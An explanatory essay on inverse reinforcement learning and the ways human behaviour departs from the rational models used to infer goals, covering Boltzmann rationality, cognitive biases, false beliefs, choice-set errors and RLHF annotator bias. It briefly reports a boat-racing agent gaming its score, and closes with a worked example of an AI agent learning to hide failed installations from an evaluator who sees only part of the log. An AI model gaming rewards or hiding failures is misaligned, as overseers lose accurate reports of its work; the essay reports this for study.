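# How people's behaviour departs from the rational models used to infer their goals

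## How goals are inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a numerical description of the goal, and a computer searches for behaviour that scores well on it. In IRL, an algorithm observes a person, called the demonstrator, doing something such as driving a car or playing a hand of poker, and searches for a reward function that would account for what the person did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced the problem under this name in 1998, but *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) notes that Kalman had studied essentially the same problem in 1964 as "inverse optimal control". Economists do something similar when they infer people's preferences from their purchases.

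Inferring people's goals from their behaviour depends on an assumption about how goals lead to actions. A man who carries an umbrella on a dry day may like umbrellas or may have misread the forecast, and his behaviour fits both explanations.

### The set-up

Suppose a woman travels to work each morning by bicycle or bus. Her *state* is everything about her situation that bears on the choice, for example that she is at home, it is ten past eight and it is raining. The *actions* are what she can do in that state, which here are cycling and catching the bus. The *transition function*, written T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The bus might get her to the office on time nine mornings out of ten, while the bicycle always gets her there on time but leaves her soaked when it rains. The *reward function* R assigns a number to each combination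 of state and action, adding for being on time and subtracting for being wet. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, she might cycle on 80% of dry mornings and 10% of wet ones.

In the simplest version of the problem, the observer, who may be a person or a program, knows the states, the actions and the transition function, sees a series of choices, and has to infer only the reward function R. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with a wrong model of the person, think these assumptions are reasonable for an expert parking a car, because an engineer can log the controls and simulate the vehicle. The assumptions are much less reasonable for a history book or a YouTube video, where somebody must first work out what the actions were.

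The *planner* is the process that turns a person's reward function (what she wants) into her policy (what she does). *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines it as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, and treats all of a person's rationality, irrationality and bias as part of it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) adds a second input, a description of the environment, because the same wants lead to different behaviour in different environments. The observer sees only the behaviour that the planner and the reward function produce together.

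Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the inference as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × ∏ P(action | state, R)

P(R), the prior, is how plausible the observer finds each reward function before seeing any actions. Reward functions that favour arriving soaked start low, because few people enjoy it. The observer then multiplies the prior by the probability, for each observed action, that someone with this reward function would have acted this way in this state. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the observer rescales the results at the end so that they add up to one. Multiplying the terms is valid only if the demonstrator follows a fixed policy, one that does not shift with what she did or saw on earlier mornings. Ramachandran and Amir state this as an assumption. The last term depends on the planner, because computing the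 probability of an action given a reward function requires some model of how the person chooses.

### The optimal person and the noisy one

In the simplest model, she always takes the best action. Q*(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible at every later step, with later rewards discounted by a fixed factor per step. An optimal demonstrator takes the action with the highest Q*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) used this model to characterise all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The set always contains the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. The model also gives every suboptimal action a probability of zero, so a single mistake makes the product zero and permanently rules out the true reward function.

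Boltzmann rationality softens this:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to her. Every action now has some probability, and better actions have exponentially more of it. The parameter β sets how reliably she picks the best. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches the optimal demonstrator. Ramachandran and Amir describe their version of the parameter as the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. Bajgar and colleagues still call this the standard model in 2026. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list it as one of three that cover most of the field, beside optimality and "maximal causal entropy", a relative of the Boltzmann model in which the person also allows for her own future randomness and so might prefer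 a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections to miss.

With two options, the formula becomes 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ)), where Δ is the difference in value between them. Suppose cycling is worth 1 more to the commuter than the bus. At β = 1 she cycles on 73% of mornings, and at β = 3 on 95%. But a difference of 3 with β = 1 also gives 95%, as does a difference of 30 with β = 0.1. Her choices reveal only the product βΔ, so observing more mornings will not separate the two factors. This is fairly harmless for one person making one kind of choice, because multiplying a reward function by a positive constant does not change the ranking of options. It matters more when β varies. If she chooses her transport carefully and her dinner when exhausted, a 73% split in each does not show that she cares equally about both.

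β also affects how quickly the observer becomes convinced. Suppose the observer considers only two reward functions and thinks them equally likely at first. Under one, the reward for cycling is 1 higher than for taking the bus, and under the other it is 1 lower. If the commuter then cycles on three mornings out of four, the probability of the pro-cycling reward function rises to 88% with β = 1 and to 99.8% with β = 3.

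The Boltzmann demonstrator is more competent than she may first appear. Q* is the correct value of each option, calculated from the true transition function over the whole future, assuming she acts perfectly after the current choice. She knows how her actions affect the world and has unlimited foresight, and her only errors come from randomness in her choices.

### Why noise is a poor stand-in for error

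Random mistakes average out over many observations. If the commuter really is a Boltzmann chooser with βΔ = 1, then 100 mornings will give an estimate of about 1 with a standard error of 0.2, and 10,000 mornings will cut the standard error to 0.02. This happens because the mistakes have no systematic direction beyond what the formula already allows for.

If the commuter still prefers cycling by the same margin but overestimates how long the ride takes, she might catch the bus on nine mornings out of ten. An observer who fits the Boltzmann model with β = 1 will then conclude that the bus is worth 2.2 more to her than the bicycle, even though she prefers the bicycle. Observing ten thousand mornings will shrink the standard error to 0.03, but the estimate will stay around 2.2. Assuming a lower β, which treats her choices as noisier, does not help either. The observer reaches the wrong conclusion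 more slowly, and the fitted preference for the bus if anything gets larger, because the product of β and that preference must stay the same to match her choices.

Rohin Shah explained in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP why a Boltzmann model misinterprets repeated mistakes. To infer the true reward function, the model would have to treat the person as flipping a coin each time and getting tails every time. That is so improbable that the model instead infers a reward function under which the person wanted the mistake. Shah and colleagues give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A model that assumes random noise can't distinguish her from a student who overestimated the work and would have liked to finish even later.

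There is still a decent case for the Boltzmann model. Filan suggested to Shah that if people err in many unknown ways, it may be most honest to use the model that assumes the least. Shah mostly agreed. A usable model has to give every action a reasonable probability and rank better actions higher, and Boltzmann rationality does this while assuming little else. He expected it to need more data than a model with the right biases built in, and probably to reach the wrong answer where mistakes are systematic. The argument therefore supports using the model when errors are unknown and scattered, but not when people make the same errors repeatedly.

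### Misspecification and unidentifiability

*Misspecification* means that the observer's model does not allow for the true relation between what people want and what they do. The Boltzmann model, for example, has no setting for a person who is wrong about the journey, such as the commuter with the exaggerated idea of the ride. *Unidentifiability* means that several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well, even when the model of the person is right. In Ramachandran and Amir's example, an agent keeps returning to a state from which its chosen action leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward at any one of the three would explain why it keeps going back.

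Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish misspecification from unidentifiability. Let R be the true reward function, g the true planner and f the planner the observer assumes. With unlimited data, the observer infers some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R), meaning that R′ would have produced the observed behaviour if the assumed planner had been correct. The model is misspecified if f and g differ. The reward function is unidentifiable if f gives the same policy for two different reward functions, whatever g is.

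More data of the same kind fixes neither unidentifiability nor misspecification. An observer can reduce unidentifiability by watching the demonstrator in other environments, where the candidate reward functions imply different actions, and Skalse and Abate cite work showing that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity. Reducing misspecification requires a better model of how the person's preferences produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever write a fully correct one outside very narrow domains, because it would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that if the observer instead assumes nothing about the planner, every reward function is compatible with every policy.

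Unidentifiability at least shows up in the results. Most large applications of IRL compute a single best guess at the reward function. Bajgar and colleagues argue for computing a probability distribution over reward functions instead, partly because it stays wide when several of them fit. This seems right, but their calculation assumes the Boltzmann formula, so the width of the distribution measures doubt within that model and leaves out doubt about the model itself. If the model is wrong, more data can narrow the distribution around the wrong reward function, as happens to the commuter's observer after 10,000 mornings.

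### Why good predictions are not enough

Testing the model's predictions would not reveal such a mistake. Suppose an observer holds back a month of the commuter's mornings and tries to forecast them. The model with the wrong sign forecasts that she will take the bus on 90% of mornings, and she does. No model that sees only the same circumstances could do better. Steinhardt and Evans's main warning is that machine learning is good at improving accuracy on things it can observe, but nobody ever observes a reward function. The observer can't test the inferred goals in the same way, because there is no held-back sample of what she really wants.

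For some purposes, inferring the wrong reward function does no harm. Skalse and Abate distinguish using IRL for imitation, where a reward function is good if it helps a machine copy the demonstrator, from using it to find out what the demonstrator wants, where the reward function has to be true. To imitate the commuter, a machine only has to take the bus nine times in ten. But if an assistant buys her an annual bus pass, it has made a mistake that she will notice when she learns how short the ride is. Ramachandran and Amir infer a reward function instead of simply copying the policy because a reward function carries over to changed circumstances, but those are also the circumstances in which a wrong one does harm.

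### Alignment and human comparisons

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, took up IRL because reward functions written by hand kept going wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a boat-racing game in which an AI agent never finished the course because it had found that it could score highly by crashing round in circles. Russell proposed in 2019 that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. Bayesian IRL fits that description closely, since the prior represents the uncertainty and the demonstrations provide the information. Shah told Filan that he had taken up the subject because he thought a superintelligent system would look like a maximiser of expected utility, so everything would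 depend on giving it the right utility function. He no longer accepts that argument.

Chatbot training now uses the same inference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators pick the better of two answers, a program fits a reward model to their picks, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that score well. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B as the logistic function of β(r(A) − r(B)), where r is an answer's score. This is the commuter's two-option formula, applied to answers instead of vehicles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes the caution that the fitted model approximates what annotators prefer, while the true reward is unobserved.

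Annotators also make systematic errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. If annotators pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one in 70% of such pairs, the fitted reward model (with β = 1) will score the wrong answer 0.85 higher. Adding more annotators with the same habit will make that estimate more precise without correcting the bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues more generally that systematic bias can survive aggregation, but it uses illustrative parameters, so it describes a mechanism without measuring it. Sometimes the data contradict the formula itself. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points to cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no assignment of scores can reproduce.

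Horter and colleagues object that fixing β means treating all departures from the rational model as uniform noise. They lower β for comparisons that a second language model flags as probably biased. This gives suspect judgements less weight but does not replace them with the judgements an unbiased annotator would have given.

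## The lists of departures and where each one enters

To correct a biased judgement rather than just give it less weight, an observer has to know what went wrong and in which direction. Several researchers have listed the things that can go wrong between what people want and what an observer sees them do. These lists overlap less than one might expect, mainly because the researchers wrote them for different purposes.

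### Errors, warning signs and variation

Steinhardt and Evans list mistakes that the observer makes about the demonstrator. The observer may misread her actions. For instance, he may assume that she could have done something that was never open to her, and conclude that she dislikes it. The observer may also misjudge her information. If she walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew this will infer that she wanted a walk. Or the observer may miss a long-term plan and see only the tedious steps towards a goal. They say there are probably other sources of error.

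They discuss forgetting and procrastination alongside missing information, but it helps to distinguish false beliefs from bad planning. The commuter who overestimates how long the bicycle ride takes is planning well from a wrong estimate, so telling her the real time would change what she does. A procrastinator already knows when the deadline is, and may plan badly even with every estimate right.

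In economics, *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what a person did, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. It lists five conditions under which the two are likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices between now and later.

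Beshears and colleagues report on passive choice at four companies that changed the default in their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% were in the plan six months after joining the company, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. An observer who took both sets of choices at face value would have to conclude that changing the default had changed how much people wanted to save for old age.

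These five conditions are warning signs, and each can produce several kinds of error. An employee may stay with a default because she keeps putting off the switch, or because she takes the default as advice. Complexity makes people postpone decisions, avoid complicated options, and choose less consistently. An observer can therefore use the list to decide which choices to distrust, but needs a more specific account of the error to correct for it.

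Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* that models of people should be personal, contextual and dynamic. A novice may demonstrate a task poorly but still be able to judge someone else's attempt. A doctor may check an AI system's information more carefully than a smartphone user would. Energy and motivation can also change during a session, which violates Ramachandran and Amir's assumption of a fixed policy. A bias correctly identified in someone at one time may therefore not describe them later.

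### One change to the Bellman equation at a time

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, build their list from an equation. The Bellman update, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, computes how good each state is for someone who plans ahead. Write V(s) for the total reward she can expect from state s onwards. Start with any guess, V₀, and improve it repeatedly:

Vᵢ₊₁(s) = max over a of Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]

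The sum runs over every state s′ she might reach, and the reward may now depend on s′ too. For each s′, the update multiplies the value of being there by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, adds the immediate reward, and weights the result by the probability of reaching s′. It then adds up the weighted results for each action and keeps the highest total. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, explain that when γ is below 1, the guesses converge on the same answer from any starting point.

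A rational demonstrator acts on that answer. Chan and colleagues change one part of the update at a time and use a parameter to set how severe the bias is.

Noise replaces the maximum in the update with a weighted average of the values of all the actions. The average is Σ x exp(βx) / Σ exp(βx), where x is the value of each action. If cycling is worth 1 and the bus 0, then with β = 1 the state is worth 0.73 instead of 1. The person then chooses by the Boltzmann formula, but with values that allow for her later mistakes.

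Two biases change the transition function, which now represents what she believes will happen. For the illusion of control, Chan and colleagues raise each probability to a power n and rescale the results to add up to one. If the bus is on time nine mornings in ten, she is 98.8% sure it will be on time when n = 2, and 75% sure when n = ½. For optimism, they multiply each probability by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and rescale. If arriving on time is worth 2 more to her than arriving late, ω = 1 raises her estimate from 90% to 98.5%, and ω = −1, which is pessimism, lowers it to 55%.

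The two formulas have similar effects when the bus is usually on time, but opposite effects when it is usually late. If the bus is on time only 30% of the time, optimism with ω = 1 raises her estimate to 76%, while the illusion of control with n = 2 lowers it to 16%. The second formula exaggerates the probability of the most likely outcome, whether good or bad. That seems closer to overconfidence in one's forecasts than to a feeling of control, except when the action usually works.

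Loss aversion changes the reward. A gain of r counts as log(1 + r) and a loss of the same size as −c log(1 + r). With c = 2, losing 10 weighs twice as much as gaining 10. Because of the logarithm, a gain of 100 counts less than twice as much as a gain of 10. Skalse and Abate mention sensitivity to risk as another departure that researchers have modelled. It has no separate parameter here, but the logarithm produces some of it. A person with this reward prefers a sure gain of 1 to an even chance of gaining 2 or nothing, but prefers an even chance of losing 2 or nothing to a sure loss of 1.

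Chan and colleagues point out that altering the reward in this way is equivalent to solving the original problem with a different reward function. A loss-averse person therefore behaves exactly like a rational person who really minds losses that much. We cannot tell from her behaviour whether the curve describes what she wants or how she misjudges it, so choosing between the two requires a normative assumption.

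Attention to peaks changes how the update combines present and future reward. The bracket becomes the larger of R and (1 − α)R + αVᵢ(s′). At α = 1, only the best single moment counts. Ignoring discounting, a person with this α would choose a holiday with one day worth 8 and two worth nothing over a holiday with three days worth 3 each, even though the total is 8 for the first and 9 for the second. Chan and colleagues intend the formula to capture duration neglect, the tendency to judge an experience by its intensity and ignore how long it lasted.

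Short-sightedness changes the discounting and is modelled in three ways. The simplest is a lower γ. Suppose a person can pay 1 today for a reward of 3 in five days. With γ = 0.99 the reward is worth 2.85 today, so she accepts. With γ = 0.7 it is worth 0.50, so she declines. The second way is to run only h updates, which leaves out everything later. With h = 5, she considers only today and the next four days, so she ignores the reward.

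Their third version is hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. The bracket becomes (R + Vᵢ(s′)) / (1 + kVᵢ(s′)). Under this formula, a single reward r that is n steps away has the value r / (1 + nkr). With r = 1 and k = 1, the reward is worth 1 now, 1/2 when it is one step away and 1/3 when it is two steps away.

This formula has the right shape, but it doesn't reproduce the best-known consequence of hyperbolic discounting. Beshears and colleagues describe how a person whose discount rate is higher in the short run may plan to make an investment and then refuse when the time comes. In the formula, moving two single rewards n steps further away adds the same amount, nk, to the reciprocal of each one's value, so it never changes which one she prefers. To represent someone who abandons her own plans, a model has to distinguish what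 she will do later from what she now wants to do later.

The formulas simplify the psychology. Chan and colleagues ran them on simulated people because an experimenter can't assign a bias to a real person or independently check what that person wants. Real people also have several biases at once, and changes to different terms in the formulas can lead to the same action. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, a household that saves little may care little about the future and forecast its health costs correctly, or it may care a great deal about the future and underestimate those costs.

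Rawat and Rust calculate that with 10 states and 2 actions, a policy contains 10 free numbers, while the discount factor, rewards and beliefs behind it contain 211. Economists often reduce the 211 by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. It rules out optimism and the illusion of control before the inference starts.

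### What the equation leaves out

Every version of the update describes someone who works out what to do. Habit is hard to fit in, because a person acting from habit may not be comparing values at all. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sketches one way to include it. The modelled person sometimes follows a default policy that reflects habit and social norms, and otherwise chooses by the Boltzmann formula. Habit is therefore modelled separately, and the Bellman update doesn't change.

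Suppose the commuter prefers cycling by 1 and has β = 1, but takes the bus without thinking on 60% of mornings. On the other mornings she chooses according to the Boltzmann formula and takes the bus 27% of the time. Altogether she takes the bus on 71% of mornings, and an observer who fits the Boltzmann formula alone infers that she prefers the bus by about 0.9.

The equation leaves out unseen plans because a demonstrator can have one without making any error. A student who spends every evening on dull exercises may be following the Bellman equation exactly, with all the reward arriving on the day she qualifies. If the observer's data end before then, the observer may mistake her goal because the data are incomplete.

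The effect of being watched is a harder case. A modeller could include the observer's presence in the state and a liking for approval in the reward, and the equation would describe a perfectly rational person who cycles to impress her colleagues. But if the observer is present on every recorded morning, the data contain no unwatched mornings for comparison, so the observer still can't tell how much of the reward comes from cycling and how much from approval.

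### From wants to record

The departures are easier to compare when arranged by steps. A person wants certain things, holds beliefs about her situation, plans what to do, and acts, and an observer obtains a record of the action. The planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann define it, covers beliefs, planning and action. Chan and colleagues work mostly within those three steps, while Steinhardt and Evans are largely concerned with what the observer fails to see or misinterprets.

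| Link | What happens there | Departures that can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | The reward function is set | Loss aversion, if she really minds losses more; cravings and anger; wanting approval when watched |
| Beliefs | She forms a view of her situation, her options and their consequences | False or missing information; forgetting; optimism; illusion of control; options she has not heard of |
| Planning | She works out what to do | Short-sightedness; procrastination; attention to peaks; limited attention; loss aversion, if she misjudges losses |
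| Action | She does something | Random noise; habits; reflexes; slips |
| Record | The observer obtains data | Misread actions; options that were never open to her; plans that outlast the data; a sample of watched behaviour only |

Several departures, including noise, enter at more than one point, and where they enter can matter a good deal to anyone acting on the inferred goals. Rawat and Rust explain that economists often derive the same choice probabilities as the Boltzmann formula from a different assumption, that the person always takes her best option but knows something the observer doesn't. On this account, the commuter takes the bus on 27% of mornings because her knee hurts or she has a parcel to carry. Her choices look random because the record omits these reasons, and none of those bus rides was a mistake. An assistant that treated them as mistakes and steered her back to the bicycle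 would make her worse off.

An unavailable option can enter through the person's beliefs, if she doesn't know about it, or through the observer's record, if the observer wrongly thinks she had it. Emotion may temporarily change what someone wants, or it may only make her look less far ahead. A default can affect an employee's choice through her beliefs, if she takes it as advice, and through her planning, if she keeps postponing the switch. Learning changes a person while she is being observed, as her beliefs improve or a deliberate choice becomes a habit.

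Marketing is harder to place. Beshears and colleagues think it may be unproblematic if people enjoy Coke more from a Coke bottle, even when they prefer Pepsi in blind tastings. The advertising has arguably changed what they want. Beshears and colleagues are more suspicious of the choice to pay high fees for an index fund (a fund that tracks a stock market index) when a nearly identical one costs a tenth as much. Investors who do this probably want the same returns as everyone else but have a false belief about how to get them.

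The order of the chain is also a simplification. In the optimism formula, the probability a person assigns to an outcome depends on its value to her, so her wants affect her beliefs. An observer who revises the estimate of how much she wants to arrive on time also has to revise the estimate of how reliable she thinks the bus is.

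## False beliefs, missing information and unavailable options

An observer who relies on facts a person didn't have will misjudge how likely her action was under each possible reward function. Steinhardt and Evans point out that nobody directly observes a person's beliefs or preferences. They think an observer can treat the person as knowing everything relevant to a narrow task, such as picking a favourite photo from a display, but that this assumption is a misspecification for most real tasks.

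### The closed café

The example of the woman who walks to a closed café can be worked out with numbers. Suppose the observer thinks she is equally likely to want a drink or a walk, and that someone who wants a walk takes this route half the time. If she wants a drink, getting one is worth 5 to her, the effort of the trip subtracts 3, and staying at home is worth 0. She chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1.

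If she knows that the café is closed, the trip is worth −3 to her if she wants a drink, and she would make it only 5% of the time. An observer who assumes she knows this and sees her set off will put the probability that she wants a drink at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 9%. Now suppose the observer assumes instead that she thinks there is an 80% chance that the café is open. The trip is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 3 = 1 to her if she wants a drink, she would make it 73% of the time, and the probability that she wants a drink rises to 59%.

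Both calculations use the same walk. It is evidence that she wanted the drink only if she thought the café had more than a 60% chance of being open, because below that a drink-seeker is less likely than a walker to take this route. The observer learns little from the better model, since 59% is close to the 50% he started from. Its main benefit is that he no longer confidently believes something false.

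The observer may learn more from what she does next. Once she has found the door locked, she knows the opening hours, and someone who wanted a drink would have only a 5% chance of coming back at the same time the next day. If she does come back then, the probability that she wanted a drink falls to about one in eight. The observer can infer this only if he keeps track of what she learned and when. He can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate what she knows. If a neighbour has told her that the café now stays open late, a trip that looks pointless to him is a sensible way to get a drink.

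Steinhardt and Evans also consider a person who takes a drug that most people know doesn't work. She may believe that it works, she may have picked up the wrong pill, or she may want its side effects. An observer who assumes that she knows the facts and meant to take this pill will conclude that she wants the side effects. In the other two cases she wants to get better, and an assistant could help by telling her about the drug or handing her the right bottle. If she takes it every day for a month, she probably didn't pick it up by mistake. But she would keep taking it whether she believed that it worked or wanted the side effects.

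The forgotten password is harder to model. Researchers usually represent limited information with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a person who can't see the whole state gives each possibility a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever she observes something. Such a person would still know her password a week after choosing it. If a real user resets her password every week, the model can't represent her forgetting, and an observer using it may infer that she wants to reset the password. Adding a general rate of forgetting wouldn't be enough, because people forget some strings of characters and remember others, as Steinhardt and Evans note.

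### Inferring beliefs and wants together

An observer can treat a person's beliefs as a second unknown and infer them along with her wants. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) sets out the general formula, following earlier work by Baker and colleagues:

P(g, b₀…b_T | actions) ∝ Σ P(g) P(s₀) P(b₀ | s₀) × ∏ P(aₜ | bₜ₋₁, g) P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ) P(bₜ | sₜ)

Here g is her goal, b is what she believes at each step, s is the true state, and the sum runs over the possible histories of true states. She chooses her action aₜ based on her goal and belief, the true state determines the result, and she then forms a new belief from what she finds. In the café example, the observer's first calculation mistakenly used the true state in place of her belief.

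*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents a model of this kind for people walking to restaurants through a small grid of streets. The unknowns were how much the walker valued each restaurant, which ones she believed were open, how noisy her choices were, and whether and how strongly she discounted the future. One walker took a long route past a closed noodle shop and ended up at a vegetarian café. She might have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, taken the long route to avoid a tempting doughnut shop, or simply chosen badly.

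The model's inferences about the walker's beliefs and desires were linked. If she was confident that the noodle shop was open, the route she took was most probable when she also liked noodles a lot. If she didn't believe it was open, how much she liked noodles made no difference to her route, so the model couldn't infer her liking for noodles from it.

Evans and colleagues then asked 40 people to explain this route and 31 people to explain another, in which the walker passed over a nearby doughnut shop and ate at a more distant one. They sorted the answers into four categories and compared them with the model's. For each route, the model and the people agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation, and both rated false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. In a separate experiment, 120 people who knew that the walker had accurate information favoured temptation as the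 explanation. They had also seen earlier trips suggesting that she liked the vegetarian café, so her knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

Agreement with human judges is a fairly weak test of the model. The walkers were drawings on a grid and had no real preferences to check the inferences against, so the experiments show only that the model explains behaviour roughly as people do. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard for testing the model as a priority.

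### When belief and desire trade off

Even with a correct joint model, an observer may be unable to separate what a person wants from what she believes. The drink-seeker's decision depends on how likely she thinks the café is to be open, multiplied by the value of the drink. An 80% chance of a drink worth 5 comes to 4, as does a 50% chance of a drink worth 8, or a certain drink worth 4. Once the effort of the trip is subtracted, women with any of these combinations of belief and desire would go on 73% of days. Ten years of observations would not distinguish them if their estimates of the chance that the café was open stayed the same. Moving the café further away wouldn't help, because it would add the same effort for all of them.

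The observer needs something that changes the woman's belief about whether the café is open without changing how much she values the drink. Suppose the café turns on a light, visible from her window, whenever it is open. When the light is on, a woman who values the drink at 4 still goes 73% of the time, one who values it at 5 goes 88% of the time, and one who values it at 8 goes more than 99% of the time. These rates let the observer distinguish between the three values, but only because the observer has assumed that she notices and trusts the light.

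In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) study false beliefs about the transition function, meaning about what one's own actions will do. A driver who misjudges an icy road, for example, may steer well for the road she imagines. Their method starts with tasks whose rewards the observer already knows, and looks for a transition function under which her actions would have been nearly optimal. It then treats that function as her beliefs when inferring what she wants in a new task, which assumes that her beliefs stay the same.

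Watching a person do one known task is not enough to infer what she believes her actions will do. If the observer only ever sees her head for one target, her actions fit the belief that every action leads straight to it. Watching her head for several targets rules this belief out. Reddy and colleagues also limit the possible beliefs by assuming that she expects only results that some available action could really produce.

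Reddy and colleagues tested their method on simulated people who moved around a grid with badly wrong beliefs. A standard inverse reinforcement learning method failed to recover the rewards when it assumed correct beliefs, but recovered them accurately when it used the beliefs learned from tasks with known rewards. Inferring beliefs and rewards together, without any such tasks, did better than chance but much worse than their method. They connect this to Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone does not determine both the planner and the reward function.

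They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Nine landing sites served as the known tasks. The players often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity, and the physics of a slower game best explained their play. An assistance program then worked out where each key press would have taken the craft in the slower game, and chose the action that would come closest to that result in the actual game. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

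The slower game is a useful description of how the players behaved, but that doesn't show they believed the game was slower. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted too late might play in much the same way. Reddy and colleagues also note that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simplified version because the real one is too hard to compute. The distinction makes little difference when designing a program to steer the craft, but it would matter to a teacher deciding whether to explain the physics or give the player more practice.

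### Options she never had

Sometimes the observer is wrong about what the person could have done. An observer who uses the Boltzmann formula has to decide which actions were open to the person, which Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) call the choice set in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that thinks she also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

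Suppose the observer starts with two equally likely reward functions. Under the first, the cheap packet is worth 1 more to the shopper than the flashy one, and under the second, the flashy packet is worth 1 more. With β = 1, each purchase of the flashy packet multiplies the odds that she prefers it by 2.7, so after five purchases the observer is 99% sure that she does. If he knew that she had noticed only the flashy packet, he would expect her to buy it under either reward function, and her purchases would leave the odds even.

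Freedman and colleagues sort these errors by how the two choice sets overlap and by whether the best option was open to the person. In their simulations, each person crossed a grid containing lava by the best route in her own choice set. An observer with a different choice set then inferred how much she minded lava and long routes. The table gives the average regret, which is the true reward lost by acting on this inference instead of the one from the correct choice set. A negative number means the mistaken choice set happened to help.

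| Class | The observer's mistake | Was the best option open to her? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options she didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options she didn't have | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so a typical mistake made no difference to what the robot did. The average regret was also close to zero when the best option was available to the person. Freedman and colleagues prove a related result for cases in which she would make the same choice from her actual options as from the options the robot assumes she has. Swapping these two sets turns any loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely. This result averages over observers who include too many options and observers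 who include too few. A particular observer may make the same mistake about the same person every time, so its losses may not cancel out.

The observer makes severe errors when a person lacks the best option and he also overlooks some of the options she did have. Suppose she can choose only between two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the observer doesn't know about the other bad route and wrongly thinks she could have taken several shorter, safer ones, she appears to have picked the worst route available. He infers that she likes long routes and lava, which is the opposite of the truth. The largest regret in such cases was 24.7, compared with 1.6 when the observer only imagined extra options.

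Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set, which makes this reversal less likely. It can still happen, as the peanuts example shows. The observer there has only added an option, but the one packet the shopper noticed is the worse of the two he thinks she considered, so he infers the opposite of what she wants. Freedman and colleagues' argument that adding options can't cause a complete reversal applies only when the person had at least two options herself. The observer would know his assumed set was wrong if the shopper chose something outside it, but everything she buys is in the set, so he has no sign of his mistake.

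### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In RLHF, an evaluator judges what an AI system did, and she may be wrong about what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model an evaluator who sees only part of the events, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses by applying the Boltzmann formula to how good she expects each outcome to be. If the training method assumes that she saw everything, it learns how good events look to her and trains the AI system to make them look good.

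In one example, an AI agent installs software and can suppress its error messages. To the evaluator, a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6, and not attempting the installation 0. When the log doesn't mention the installation, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent never tried and a 10% chance that it hid a failure. She therefore values that log at −0.6 and a log showing the error at −5. The agent learns to hide its failures, even though she would rather know about them.

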